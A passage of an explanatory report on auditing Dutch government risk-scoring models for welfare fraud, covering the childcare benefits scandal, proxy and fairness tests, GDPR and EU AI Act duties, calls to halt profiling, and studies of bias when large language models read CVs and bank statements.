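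Auditors have three common ways to look for proxies, and the invented example shows how each can mislead.

**Predicting nationality from the inputs.** The auditor trains a second model to predict from the remaining inputs whether an applicant is Dutch. In the example, a quarter of the people with the trait are non-Dutch, compared with about 5 per cent of those without it, so the trait carries a lot of information about nationality. The share of correct predictions would not show this, because most people with the trait are still Dutch. Predicting "Dutch" for everyone is right 90 per cent of the time, and using the trait does not improve on that. The auditor therefore has to compare the predicted probabilities. A clear result would show that the inputs contain information about nationality, but not whether the risk scores depend on it.

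Removing an input and rescoring directly measures that input's effect on selection. Without the trait, the office in the example would have to choose at random. The selection ratio would fall from 3 to 1, and the office would find just as many errors. But real inputs overlap, so an auditor should also remove related ones together, such as the age of the citizen number and the number of times someone has moved, and retrain the model each time.

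The ministry's 2022 analysis compared the average characteristics of selected people with those of all recipients. It found differences on many indicators and inferred that a selected person would probably still have been selected if one characteristic had been different. Averages cannot establish this, because some people will have scored just above the cut-off. Only rescoring their applications with one characteristic changed would show how many would have fallen below it.

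An auditor would have had to compare Dutch and non-Dutch applicants who were otherwise similar. In the 2019 list, 86.9 per cent of the people with the highest scores were single, compared with 14.0 per cent of everyone else, and 82.3 per cent had a household income below €20,000, compared with 7.3 per cent. A sensible test would be whether the model scored Dutch and non-Dutch single parents on low incomes in the same way.

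But this comparison can hide a proxy for nationality. In the example, the office selects everyone with the trait and nobody without it, so Dutch and non-Dutch applicants who match on the trait have the same chance of selection. An auditor who compared only matching applicants would find no difference, although the office checks non-Dutch applicants three times as often. An auditor should hold a characteristic equal only if there is independent evidence that it affects errors.

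All these tests require someone to decide which groups to compare. Clustering, as in the study of DUO's data, can suggest groups nobody had thought of. The agency also needs some access to data on the protected trait. The developers of the Latin American child-welfare model had left out indigenous status, but the model still predicted higher risks for indigenous children than for other children. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that leaving it out only made the difference impossible to monitor with the model's own variables. They recommended recording indigenous and migrant status for evaluation alone.

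### When a correlated input can stay

Almost any fact about a household correlates with origin to some degree, so banning every correlated input would end risk selection, which some would welcome. An agency that wants to keep a correlated input should have to show that it predicts real errors, that no less harmful input would work as well, and that the benefit justifies the burden on the affected group.

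One input in the office's rent benefit model, whether the stated rent was divisible by ten, could point to a specific mistake. The office probably assumed that tenants who copy the figure from a lease usually enter cents. The rent was divisible by ten in 42 per cent of the selected applications and 6 per cent of all applications. This input concerns what the applicant wrote on the form, and a reviewer can check the figure by asking for the lease. The age of a citizen number, by contrast, describes the person and suggests no particular mistake.

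Many inputs are relevant to entitlement but can also flag parents with legitimate claims. The childcare model calculated how many hours a month the parent who worked least would have to work to justify the childcare claimed. The average was 147 hours in the selected group and 57 among all recipients. This input is directly relevant to entitlement, because parents can claim only if they work or study. But a single parent with a full-time job legitimately needs a lot of childcare, so an audit would still have had to test the input on single parents.

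Even strong evidence that a trait predicts errors does not settle whether the office should use it. Suppose random checks in the invented example had found errors in 20 per cent of applications with the trait and 5 per cent of those without it, in both nationality groups. Checking everyone with the trait would uncover 480 errors, compared with about 206 from the same number of random checks, so the trait would help find errors. But the office would also check 480 of the 860 non-Dutch applicants who had made no error (56 per cent) and 1,440 of the 8,280 Dutch ones (17 per cent).

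A flag would be right equally often in both groups, so this is the same kind of conflict between fairness measures that Amsterdam faced. Whether the office may use the trait should depend heavily on what a check involves. A higher chance of being checked may be acceptable if a guide just phones to confirm the childcare hours, but it is much harder to accept if the check delays a new payment for months.

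### Accuracy, reviewers and consequences

*Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* reports that 60 to 70 per cent of the childcare and rent applications selected by the model ended with a lower benefit or none. This figure partly reflects how strictly reviewers applied the rules, and it means little as evidence for the model without the corresponding figure for random checks. The model would have added little if reviewers had corrected 55 per cent of random applications, but a lot if they had corrected only 10 per cent.

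The same comparison could have settled a later disagreement. The 2024 inquiry criticised the model for lacking statistically relevant risk indicators, while the ministry said the office had used only indicators with predictive value. Both could be right if the indicators predicted the office's decisions well but actual errors badly.

A model can also score well on a summary statistic but perform poorly at the threshold where an agency acts. The child-welfare model scored 0.94 on a common measure of ranking quality, which means that 94 per cent of the time it would rank a randomly chosen child who was later separated from their family above a randomly chosen child who was not. At the threshold for alerts, it missed about one in four of the children who were separated. Roughly 3 children in 1,000 were separated. With alerts for 50 of every 1,000 children, these figures imply that only about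 two of the 50 would be separated.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard also found that the system scored 16- and 17-year-olds and children without information on their parents every month, even though the developers had excluded both groups from training and testing. An auditor of the childcare model could have checked for this problem by comparing the training examples with the applicants the model was about to score.

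The audit would next have had to test how reviewers handled the flagged applications. A 2013 trial could have given them 100 selected applications and recorded what they asked for, whether parents understood the letter and how many replied. The agency's later study shows what such a trial might have found. Staff examined 600 childcare applications selected by the model and 600 that the office had selected because the benefit was large.

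| | Selected by the model | Selected for a large benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Office asked for information by letter | 448 of 600 | 499 of 600 |
| Reply missing or incomplete | 221 of 448 | 197 of 499 |
| Office then sent a reminder | 71 of 221 | 14 of 197 |

When the office sent no reminder, it went straight to reducing or stopping the benefit. In the agency's sample, about half of the letters to applicants selected by the model received no complete reply, which should have raised doubts about the letters as well as the applicants. The agency chose the sample by outcome, so this share does not describe everyone the model selected.

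The study found no sign of harsher treatment after selection by the model. This helps separate the model's effects from those of the office's general methods. But the comparison group went through the same strict system, and its members were even less likely to get a reminder, so the finding does not show that the treatment was acceptable. An audit before deployment would have had to judge the treatment by what a parent who had made a small mistake could reasonably bear.

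The study also gives the best available figure for the overlap between the model and the scandal. By early 2024, about 5,500 of the more than 80,000 people the model had selected for review of either benefit had been officially recognized as victims. The model did not necessarily cause their losses, since the office could also have checked them for other reasons.

Scores can also be used on people an auditor never considered. Besides using them in the group investigations of childcare agencies, the office used scores to help choose addresses for joint inspections with other authorities, and to help decide whether to investigate people whose names had come up in work on terrorist financing. It continued these uses until July 2020, with scores from the model's last run in late 2019. PwC found that sharing scores with such partnerships had not directly led to benefit cuts. An auditor in 2013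 could not have tested uses that nobody had yet planned, but could have approved the scores for one purpose only and required a new audit for any other.

### Testing the whole process and every new version

*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) shows how much a test of overall results can miss. It examined about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies from 2017 to 2022 at Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency. An analyst there turns an employer's vacancy into search terms, and a commercial platform called TalentClue returns matching candidates. The analyst then draws up a shortlist, and the employer decides whom to hire. Galdón-Clavell also co-wrote the account of the child-welfare audit.

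Women made up 51.5 per cent of registered candidates and 49.8 per cent of those hired, a difference small enough to be due to chance. An auditor who looked only at these totals would have passed the system, even though analysts shortlisted women for 9.0 per cent of the full-time jobs for which they were considered, compared with 11.9 per cent for men. In jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000, the figures were 7.4 per cent for women and 9.5 per cent for men. The data included no one aged 55 or over, although this age group made up 15.6 per cent of the city's labour force.

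The audit could not establish what caused the gaps. The agency did not know how TalentClue ranked candidates, and analysts kept no record of their search terms. The data did not include qualifications or experience, so the audit could not compare candidates with similar backgrounds, and 24 per cent of the records did not include gender. The reassuring hiring figure may be the weakest, because the agency did not systematically collect information on what happened after the shortlist.

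An audit of the whole process around the 2013 model would have had to count applicants by nationality at each step: high score, review, request for documents, correction, reclaim and refusal of a personal repayment plan. Moderate differences at successive steps multiply into a large one. If non-Dutch applicants were three times as likely as Dutch applicants to be reviewed, and reviewers were one and a half times as likely to reduce the benefit of those they reviewed, non-Dutch applicants would be four and a half times as likely to lose money as a result. An auditor who saw only the scores would miss the second difference.

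The results also change over time. In Barcelona the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates narrowed from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, with no documented retraining or deliberate correction. Over the same period the overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18 to 9 per cent. The gap may have narrowed because the system became fairer, or because more competition for each vacancy reduced both rates.

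The childcare model changed much faster, because the office kept retraining it. *Indicatoren gebruikt bij het risicoclassificatiemodel voor kinderopvangtoeslag door de jaren heen*, a ministry list of the inputs used each year from 2014 to 2019, shows that some were used only in certain years. The model used the number of people registered at the address in all six years, but it used the applicant's number of moves in only three years and the number of changes in payment method in only two. Approval of the April 2013 model would soon have been out of date.

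Because a full audit every month would have been impractical, the office could have kept a fixed set of test applications and recalculated the selection ratios and proxy tests after each retraining, leaving the old version in place until the new one passed. It could also have checked a new random sample of applications once or twice a year to keep the accuracy figures up to date. These checks would have required a record of every version, but the office documented no training before March 2016. If it could not manage even the automated tests each month, it should have retrained the model less often.

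### Whether audits give bad systems cover

Critics of auditing fear that an agency will commission a narrow test, pass it and use the result to deflect criticism. Evidence from New York City, which has required annual bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, gives this view some support. Galdón-Clavell cites a study of 391 employers covered by the requirement, which found that only 5 per cent had published an audit. Of the published audits, 96 per cent reported impact ratios above 0.8, the usual American benchmark. The tools may have been mostly fair, but employers with bad results also had a reason not to publish them.

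In 2013, the deputy National Ombudsman accepted the design of the benefits office's risk rules and warned only about their possible effects, which nobody had to measure. A narrow formal audit could have done more damage, because an auditor who only had to check whether the model found "incorrect" applications, as the office defined them, might well have approved it.

The child-welfare audit was much more thorough, but the institutions that commissioned it never published the report, which they received in March 2020. Galdon Clavell and Magaard do not know whether anyone adopted their recommendations and assume that the system still scores children. Outsiders cannot check the audit because the only public account is the auditors' own paper. In it, they also argue that funders should require more independent evaluation, a field in which their own organisation works.

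Galdon Clavell and Magaard also mention a case from Buenos Aires in which technical examiners reported to a court that could act on their findings. Civil society groups had challenged the city's facial recognition system, which was legally restricted to a list of fugitives. The court-ordered examinations showed that officials had used it to run searches on more than 15,000 people who were not on the list, and the groups won a ruling that the system was unconstitutional.

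These cases differ mainly in who controlled the result. The tax office would have had to publish the tests and stopping points for the 2013 model before anyone ran the tests, so that it could not later choose the measures on which the model did well. The auditor would have needed the right to publish without the office's consent. Someone outside the office would have needed the power to stop the launch, because the office's managers were under pressure from parliament to show that they were acting against fraud.

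## What the law now requires before a government risk model is used

Today, an agency would have to write several documents before launching a model like the benefits office's 2013 model. No law yet in force in the Netherlands expressly requires the agency to run the model on past applications and count whom the model selects. From 2 December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require such models to be tested, but the agency may do the testing itself.

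| Duty | In force for a new benefits model? | Test or document? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection impact assessment (GDPR, Article 35) | Yes | Document | The agency; the regulator if a high risk remains |
| Limits on automated decisions (GDPR, Article 22) | Yes | Neither; the agency needs a legal basis with safeguards | Regulator and courts |
| Ban on discrimination | Yes | Neither beforehand; evidence if someone complains | Courts and equality bodies |
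| Rules on risk, data and accuracy (AI Act, Articles 9, 10 and 15) | From 2 December 2027 | Test and document | The agency |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment (AI Act, Article 27) | From 2 December 2027 | Document | The agency, which informs a supervisor |
| Registration in an EU database (AI Act, Article 49) | In practice from 2 December 2027 | Document | Supervisor and public |
| Dutch Algorithm Register | Voluntary | Document | Public |
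| Dutch human rights impact assessment for algorithms | No general legal duty | Document | The agency |
| Dutch government's algorithm framework | Guidance | Recommends both | The agency |

### The data protection impact assessment

Article 35 of the GDPR requires an impact assessment before an organisation processes personal data in a way that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. One example it gives is extensive profiling that leads to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. The Dutch regulator's own list of cases that require an assessment includes large-scale processing to combat fraud, for instance by social services. A model that scores benefit applications would probably fall into at least one of these categories.

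In a data protection impact assessment under Article 35 of the GDPR, the organisation must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people and set out measures to reduce them. A careful agency would run the model to measure those risks, but Article 35 does not prescribe any test, so an agency could complete the assessment without counting any of the model's selections.

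If a high risk remains despite the measures, the agency must consult the regulator before it starts. The regulator has eight weeks to respond, or up to 14 in complex cases, and can prohibit the processing. This power comes close to the power to stop a launch, which a pre-deployment audit needs. But the agency itself assesses the remaining risk, so an optimistic assessment lets it avoid consulting the regulator. Agencies also skip the assessment, as the Court of Audit found with Persoonlijk begeleiden.

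The GDPR puts indirect pressure on agencies to test their risk models. The regulator found DUO in breach because nobody could objectively justify the distinctions in its student-grant profile, and an agency can usually get the evidence for such a justification only by testing. But the finding came 12 years after DUO introduced the profile.

### SyRI: a model that nobody outside could check

SyRI, short for Systeem Risico Indicatie ("system risk indication"), was a Dutch government system that linked records from different public bodies to find possible benefit, tax and labour fraud. Dutch law allowed it to use 17 categories of data, including work, debts, housing and education. If it flagged someone, the authorities received a "risk report" and could investigate.

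Several civil rights organisations sued the state. The government refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people could then adapt their behaviour to avoid detection. On 5 February 2020 the district court of The Hague held that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state could use new technology for it. But they objected that neither they nor the people affected could check how SyRI worked. The state had used it only in so-called problem districts, which created a risk of discrimination. Without access to the model, the court could not tell whether the state had dealt with that risk. The judges also criticised the lack of an independent check, before each project, on whether linking so many records was necessary.

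The state did not appeal. The judgment concerns one statute and does not require every agency to commission an audit. But an agency that keeps its model secret now risks losing in court even if nobody can prove the model discriminates. Publishing a list of inputs, as Rotterdam did, might not be enough to avoid that risk.

### SCHUFA: when a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects. In 2020 the Dutch regulator held that the article did not cover the childcare model, because an official reviewed each selected application.

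On 7 December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice took a stricter view of human involvement. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated a score for her. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the person would have no effective protection, because the lender would not know how the score was calculated and SCHUFA, which did know, would not be treated as having made a decision.

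Whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies to the childcare model depends on which decision one looks at. The officials who set the amount of benefit gathered their own evidence without seeing the score, so they probably did not draw strongly on it. But the score largely determined whose file they reviewed, and a new applicant could wait months for payment in the meantime. If that delay affects a parent seriously enough, the selection could fall under Article 22. The SCHUFA ruling does not settle this, since it concerned a loan contract and two separate companies.

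Article 22 of the GDPR has exceptions, including for decisions that national law authorises with suitable safeguards. The general Dutch exception for public tasks does not cover profiling, so an agency whose selections fell under the article would normally need a more specific law or the person's explicit consent. Parliament could write a test into such a law, but neither the GDPR nor the judgment requires one.

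### When the AI Act treats a benefits model as high-risk

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, and its Annex III lists many of them (European Union, 2024). Point 5(a) covers AI that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits, and to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Point 5(b), on credit scoring, exempts AI used to detect financial fraud. Point 5(a) has no such exemption, so an agency cannot avoid the rules by calling its model a fraud detector.

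The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of worked examples, treats a model that only picks files for review as covered by point 5(a), even though an official then decides on eligibility. One example is a system that flags sickness benefit applications for possible irregularities before a case handler takes over. The Commission considers it high-risk because a flag can lead to further scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal. The childcare model's flags had much the same effects. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard likewise concludes from the Commission's draft guidelines that human involvement does not change the classification.

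The interpretations in the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (May 2026) are not binding, and a court could read the Act differently.

The EU AI Act exempts from its high-risk rules some Annex III systems that do only narrow or preparatory work, such as translating an application. It never exempts an Annex III system that profiles people. A model that scores individual benefit applicants falls within Annex III and profiles them, so the agency cannot claim the exemption. Profiling alone does not make a system high-risk, so a shop that profiles its customers is not automatically covered.

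Systems that offer help are harder to classify. The Commission leaves out AI that only identifies people who need preventive care, provided nobody uses the results to influence access to that care. The benefits agency could make a similar argument for the predictive successor it wants to build for Persoonlijk begeleiden. The argument would be weaker if other staff could still check or reduce parents' benefits based on what the parents tell their guides.

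Two outright bans in the AI Act have applied since February 2025. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives their wording. One prohibits predicting whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. The other prohibits social scoring that leads to unfavourable treatment in an unrelated context, or to treatment out of proportion to the person's behaviour. A model that predicts mistakes on a form is not predicting crime, but one that predicts deliberate fraud comes closer to doing so. The benefits office described its model as a fraud measure in one place and a way to catch errors in another. An office that did the same now would have to decide which it was.

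### Whether a points system is AI

The AI Act applies only to systems that infer from their input how to produce outputs such as predictions or recommendations. Its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. Whether the Act covers a points-based risk score therefore depends more on how someone arrived at the points than on how complicated the score looks.

| Dutch system | How it scored or ranked people | AI under the Act? |
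|---|---|---|
| Childcare model | Weights learned from past decisions | Very likely |
| Rotterdam's welfare model | Decision trees learned from past investigations | Very likely |
| Smart Check | Points learned from past investigations | Very likely |
| DUO's student-grant profile | Points set by people | Probably not |
| Persoonlijk begeleiden | Database query with a fixed ranking | Probably not |

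Suppose two agencies use the same scorecard, which adds 10 points for living near one's parents. One agency derived the 10 points from past cases with statistical software, and the other agreed on them in a meeting. Probably only the first agency has to follow the AI Act, even though students get identical scores from both.

A system does not have to learn from data to count as AI under the Act. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It includes expert systems in a list of AI technologies, and it keeps a rule that the data requirements for high-risk systems not trained on data apply only to the test data. A program that draws inferences from hundreds of rules could therefore count as AI, though a formula with three inputs is much less likely to.

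DUO used its profile for eleven years, and the profile indirectly discriminated by origin. Yet the Act's testing duty would probably not cover a new version. The GDPR and equality law would still apply.

### Testing by the agency itself

The Act gives one set of duties to the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and puts it into service under its own name, and another to the deployer, which uses it. The benefits office built and used its own model, so it would have had both sets of duties. A city that hired a consultancy, as Rotterdam did, could still have both if it put the model into service under its own name.

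Before anyone uses a high-risk system, its provider must test it against measures and thresholds chosen in advance. Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires training data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. The provider must also record what it assumes the data measure, look for biases likely to lead to prohibited discrimination and take steps against them. The system's technical file must contain signed and dated test reports.

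Several of the childcare model's faults would have been hard to reconcile with these rules. The office would have had to explain why an application with a missing document counted as "incorrect", and whether files chosen by suspicious officials could represent all parents. But the Act sets no maximum selection ratio and does not specify which measure of fairness to use when measures conflict. Under the Act, Amsterdam could have tested Smart Check only on its preferred measure, the false positive share, even though that measure can hide inequality.

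For benefits models, the provider carries out the conformity assessment, the formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements, and signs the declaration. According to the Omnibus, outside assessors currently have a role only for the biometric systems in Annex III. An office under political pressure to act against fraud could therefore choose the thresholds, run the tests and approve its own model.

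Once a risk model is in use, a national market surveillance authority can investigate it and order corrections. Bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documentation through that authority and, if the documents do not settle whether someone's rights were violated, ask it to organise a technical test. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights could use such a power in discrimination cases, but only after the model had started to affect people.

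A provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. If a model keeps learning, changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial. The childcare office could have avoided a new assessment for each monthly recalculation of weights by describing the recalculation in advance. An unplanned input, or a new use such as sharing scores with fraud investigators, would be much harder to justify under that exception.

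### Sensitive data for bias tests

To test for discrimination by ethnic origin, an agency needs some information about origin, which is special-category data. The Omnibus moved the AI Act's exception allowing the use of such data in these tests from Article 10 to a new Article 4a and widened it. Providers of high-risk systems could already rely on the exception. Deployers and developers of other AI now can too, but the article expressly places no duty to test on them.

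The agency must show that other data, including anonymised data, would not be enough. It must restrict access to the data, keep them from other parties, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. The National Law Review reported that the EU's data protection authorities asked for such limits in January 2026. The final text allows the processing only where it is "strictly necessary".

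Dutch agencies may rarely meet that condition. Statistics Netherlands counted DUO's students by origin without giving DUO data on individuals, and an agency that can get the same service will struggle to show that it needs to hold the data itself. If nationality is not special-category data, as the regulator found in the childcare case, counting by nationality does not require the exception.

### The rights assessment and the EU database

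Before a public body first uses a high-risk model for benefits, Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires it to write a fundamental rights impact assessment. The assessment must describe how and how often the body will use the model, whom the model may affect, what harm could follow, how people will supervise it, and what happens if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The body must then send the results to the market surveillance authority, but it does not need the authority's approval.

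This assessment covers more than the scores. The childcare office would have had to consider what happened after a flag, including delayed payments and reclaims of a whole year's benefit. But it could have described those consequences without changing them or measuring how often they occurred. Under the Omnibus, a public body may refer to its data protection impact assessment or copy parts of it. This saves work, but a weak analysis can end up in both documents.

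The provider must enter the system in an EU database. A public body must register its use of the system, with summaries of both assessments, and may not use an unregistered one. It must also tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. A parent would then at least know that a model had played a part, which the benefits office did not explain in its letters.

### The new dates and the older systems

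The duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards were late and member states had not finished setting up their supervisory authorities. The exception for using sensitive data in bias tests is already available.

The Act's registration rules were not postponed, but they apply only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems do not take effect until December 2027.

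The Act generally applies to systems already in use on its starting date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An agency that launches a model in November 2027 and leaves its design unchanged therefore has more than two and a half years to comply, while an agency that launches the same model a month later must comply from the start. It is unclear whether regular retraining would count as a significant change in design.

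According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the Act is expected to take full effect in 2028, when the rules for AI in regulated products begin. Some older government models may still not fully comply in 2030.

### The Dutch instruments

The Netherlands has its own tools that apply whether or not a system counts as AI. The national Algorithm Register, online since December 2022, can include a simple points system or a database query. The government set up the State Commission against Discrimination and Racism (Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme), an independent advisory body, partly because of the childcare scandal. In *Principes voor profilering* (2026), the commission found that the register was incomplete and relied on agencies to volunteer and classify their algorithms.

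The human rights impact assessment for algorithms, known by its Dutch initials IAMA, is a questionnaire that researchers at Utrecht University developed for the interior ministry in 2021. Lawyers, data specialists, managers and others use it to discuss why the agency wants the algorithm, what data it uses, how staff will act on it and which rights it affects. IAMA does not test the model, though the group may discover that nobody has tested it. In 2022 the lower house passed a motion asking for such an assessment to become compulsory before the government uses algorithms to evaluate people or make decisions about them. A motion of this kind creates no legal duty for agencies.

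The algorithm framework (*Algoritmekader*) is the interior ministry's online guide to the laws that apply and the measures it recommends at each stage of an algorithm's life, including tests for bias. The guide has no legal force, though many of the laws it lists are binding. Agencies can use it to plan a good audit, but they can also skip recommended tests that no law requires.

Equality law also has a gap. Article 1 of the constitution prohibits discrimination by the government, but the general equal treatment act does not cover many of the decisions that authorities impose on people. According to a letter from the Dutch government, the State Commission, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights and the national coordinator against discrimination asked in March 2023 for the act to cover these decisions. The change would give students and benefit claimants a simpler way to complain, but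 again only after a system had affected them.

### The case for stopping

The State Commission doubts that better tests would be enough. Its report of 7 May 2026 advises the government to stop its current data-driven profiling and limit its further spread. Agencies could instead check people at random or check everyone.

The Commission argues that the law does not limit profiling enough, that models learn from earlier selective enforcement, and that agencies often cannot show that profiling works better than random checks. It also considers profiling a political decision about how the government treats its citizens, and objects to officials presenting it as a technical choice.

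One concern is that different agencies may keep selecting the same people, which an audit of any single model would not detect. Suppose five agencies each check 5 per cent of one group and 2.5 per cent of another every year, and their selections are independent. Each agency checks the first group at twice the rate of the second. But about 2.3 per cent of the first group and 0.6 per cent of the second will face at least two checks in a year, a ratio of almost 4. If the agencies use similar inputs, such as income or address, even more of the checks will fall on the same people.

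If the government continues anyway, the Commission says it must show in advance that a profile has no direct or indirect discriminatory effects, and then keep monitoring it. Taken literally, this requirement is close to a ban, because no test can prove that an effect is completely absent. Amsterdam had the same difficulty when it dropped Smart Check because it lacked certainty. An agency could meet a more practical standard, such as a maximum unexplained difference between groups, but someone would have to set that standard first.

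NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026) describes the advice as a temporary halt until safeguards are in place, but the report's own summary gives no end date. According to NL Times, the Commission acknowledged that stopping would significantly affect government agencies.

Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion*, published in June 2026, defines risk profiling as assessing how likely people are to violate a law or rule. In the accompanying statement, *Risk profiling systems used to identify potential offenders*, Amnesty calls for a permanent legal ban on the practice in law enforcement, migration and social security. The ban would cover hand-written rules as well as models that learn, even when a human makes the final decision. It would therefore prohibit DUO's profile, although that profile probably falls outside the AI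 Act.

Amnesty argues that past fraud data reflect whom the authorities chose to investigate and how they interpreted what they found. Fraud is also hard to observe, so developers often use honest mistakes as a substitute. Amnesty believes that statistical adjustments cannot remove these problems, and it rejects even random samples as ground truth for building risk profiles.

The childcare model is a strong example of using mistakes as a proxy for fraud, since its training files could not show intent. This objection is weaker for a simple error that an official can verify, such as claiming 120 hours of childcare instead of 90. A random sample removes the distortion caused by choosing whom to check, though it does not correct for officials who judge foreign applicants more harshly. Prediction also sometimes works modestly well. Distance helped to predict misuse among some of DUO's students,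 and Rotterdam's model was reportedly 50 per cent more accurate than random selection.

### The cost of the alternatives

Rotterdam's figures also show a drawback of random selection. If 21 per cent of recipients have an irregularity, 1,500 random investigations would find about 315, which the model could find with 1,000. Random selection would therefore put about 500 more people through an investigation that found nothing. It would spread that burden evenly, while the model placed more of it on people with poor Dutch. Whether 500 extra investigations are acceptable depends heavily on whether they involve a request for a bank statement or a home visit in which an investigator counts toothbrushes.

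Checking everyone by hand is often impossible. Staff reviewed roughly 4,400 of the childcare model's selections a year. At that rate, checking all 583,000 households on the benefit once would take more than 130 years. A computer could instead compare every application with childcare invoices and wage records, and an official could review the mismatches. This seems compatible with Amnesty's position, because a mismatch concerns what that person reported, not what similar people did in the past.

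A system that treats everyone alike can still do great harm. Amnesty's statement includes Australia's automated debt recovery scheme, known as Robodebt, among its examples. It compared the earnings that benefit recipients reported with averages calculated from annual tax records. People with irregular work often appeared to have earned too much in the weeks when they received benefits, and the government wrongly demanded money from hundreds of thousands of them.

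Leaving the choice to officials can also lead to unequal selection. At DUO, the gap between groups grew much wider once staff chose whom to check, and Amsterdam's caseworkers showed a bias of their own. Banning profiles while leaving staff free to follow their instincts could make selection less equal and harder to examine.

The Dutch government has not yet chosen between these positions. In 2024 the education ministry said it still needed some form of risk-based checking for student grants. In a progress letter to parliament in mid-2026, the government said it would respond to the profiling advice and the State Commission's final report together (Dutch government, 2026). It was also working on a discrimination test for public services, which the Commission had proposed earlier. In *Motie van het lid Beckerman* of 10 June, Beckerman (2026) asked the government to carry out the Commission's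 recommendations on profiling. A month later, the interior minister sent the advice to the senate with the letter *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2026).

An independent audit before use would be a workable middle ground between a ban and the self-assessment that the AI Act allows. An agency could use random checks by default and switch to a risk model only after an auditor had shown that the model found substantially more real errors than random checks did and kept differences between groups within a published limit. The random checks would supply the evidence for that comparison. Rotterdam's model might well have failed such a test, and DUO's profile almost certainly would have, since two of its three inputs did not predict misuse well enough. The test would not answer the objection that people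 should not face suspicion because they resemble others, which is a reason to prohibit some uses however well a model performs.

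## Where general-purpose AI differs

The 2013 model did one job, using a list of inputs that an auditor could read. A benefits office today might instead use a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Its developer trains it on enormous amounts of text, after which it can respond to almost any written instruction (a prompt). The same model can summarise a file, translate a letter or suggest which applicants to check. EU law calls such models general-purpose AI.

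| | Childcare model | Large language model |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Ranking applications for review | Whatever the prompt asks for |
| Input | Several dozen indicators | Free text, such as letters and case notes |
| People affected | Applicants for a known benefit | Unknown to the developer |
| Outcome to test against | The office's decision after a review | Often none |
| Responsibility | One agency | A developer, often an integrator, and the office |
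| Changes | The office retrained it, as often as monthly | The supplier can update or replace it |

*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) distinguishes four roles: the company that develops the model, the fine-tuner that trains it further, the integrator that builds it into a product, and the deployer that uses the product. The Dutch benefits office did all of this work for its own model. An office that rents access to a language model controls little more than the prompt and what its staff do with the answer.

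The benefits office also knew whom its model would score, whereas the developer of a language model doesn't know whether people will use it on American CVs or Dutch payslips.

The hardest problem for an auditor is probably that there is no outcome to check a summary against. The benefits office could have corrected its record of past errors by re-examining files, but two good summaries of the same file can differ in almost every sentence, so someone has to decide which omissions count as mistakes. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), a study with a large Canadian child welfare agency, found that language models could trace themes through a family's case but could not correctly identify which notes concerned the family's goals, especially in complex cases. A summary that leaves out such a note may still read well.

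### Proxy variables in free text

Deleting nationality from the childcare model at least removed the most direct route to discrimination. A letter has no nationality field to delete, and the writer's name, address, dialect, grammatical mistakes or a remark about volunteering at a mosque can all suggest where she comes from.

In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) tested how much information about ethnic or cultural background remains in a CV after an employer removes the obvious fields. They wrote 20 CVs for professional jobs in Sydney and made 31 versions of each, changing only the section on activities and interests. Every version listed English as the only language. Nine open-weight models, which anyone can download, identified the intended background about 76 per cent of the time. They were always right when the clues were explicit, but their success ranged from 9 to 69 per cent when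 the clues were faintest.

A model that can infer someone's background does not necessarily score them differently because of it. When the same models scored the CVs for suitability, the average difference between minority and Anglo candidates was less than 0.13 points on a 100-point scale. An auditor who tested only whether the text revealed origin would have flagged a difference with almost no practical effect.

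Names had a much larger effect on how models read bank statements. In *MortarBench*, Toles, Lu and colleagues (2026) inserted deposits from people with different names and asked seven models which deposits could be of foreign origin. The models flagged 15.7 per cent of deposits from people with English names and 74.0 per cent of those from people with other names. They flagged 92.4 per cent when the names were in Arabic, Hindi or Chinese script, and 52.9 per cent when the same names were in Latin letters. Tidalwave, a vendor that employs some of the researchers, helped fund the work.

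The figure for Latin letters is the most relevant to a Dutch office, but the models differed widely. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 marked none of those deposits as foreign, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked all of them. The question asked what "could be" foreign, which encouraged guessing, and the researchers used only ten names per language. Still, an office looking for undeclared income from abroad might ask a similar question. If the model used surnames as evidence, the office would be selecting people by origin even without a nationality field.

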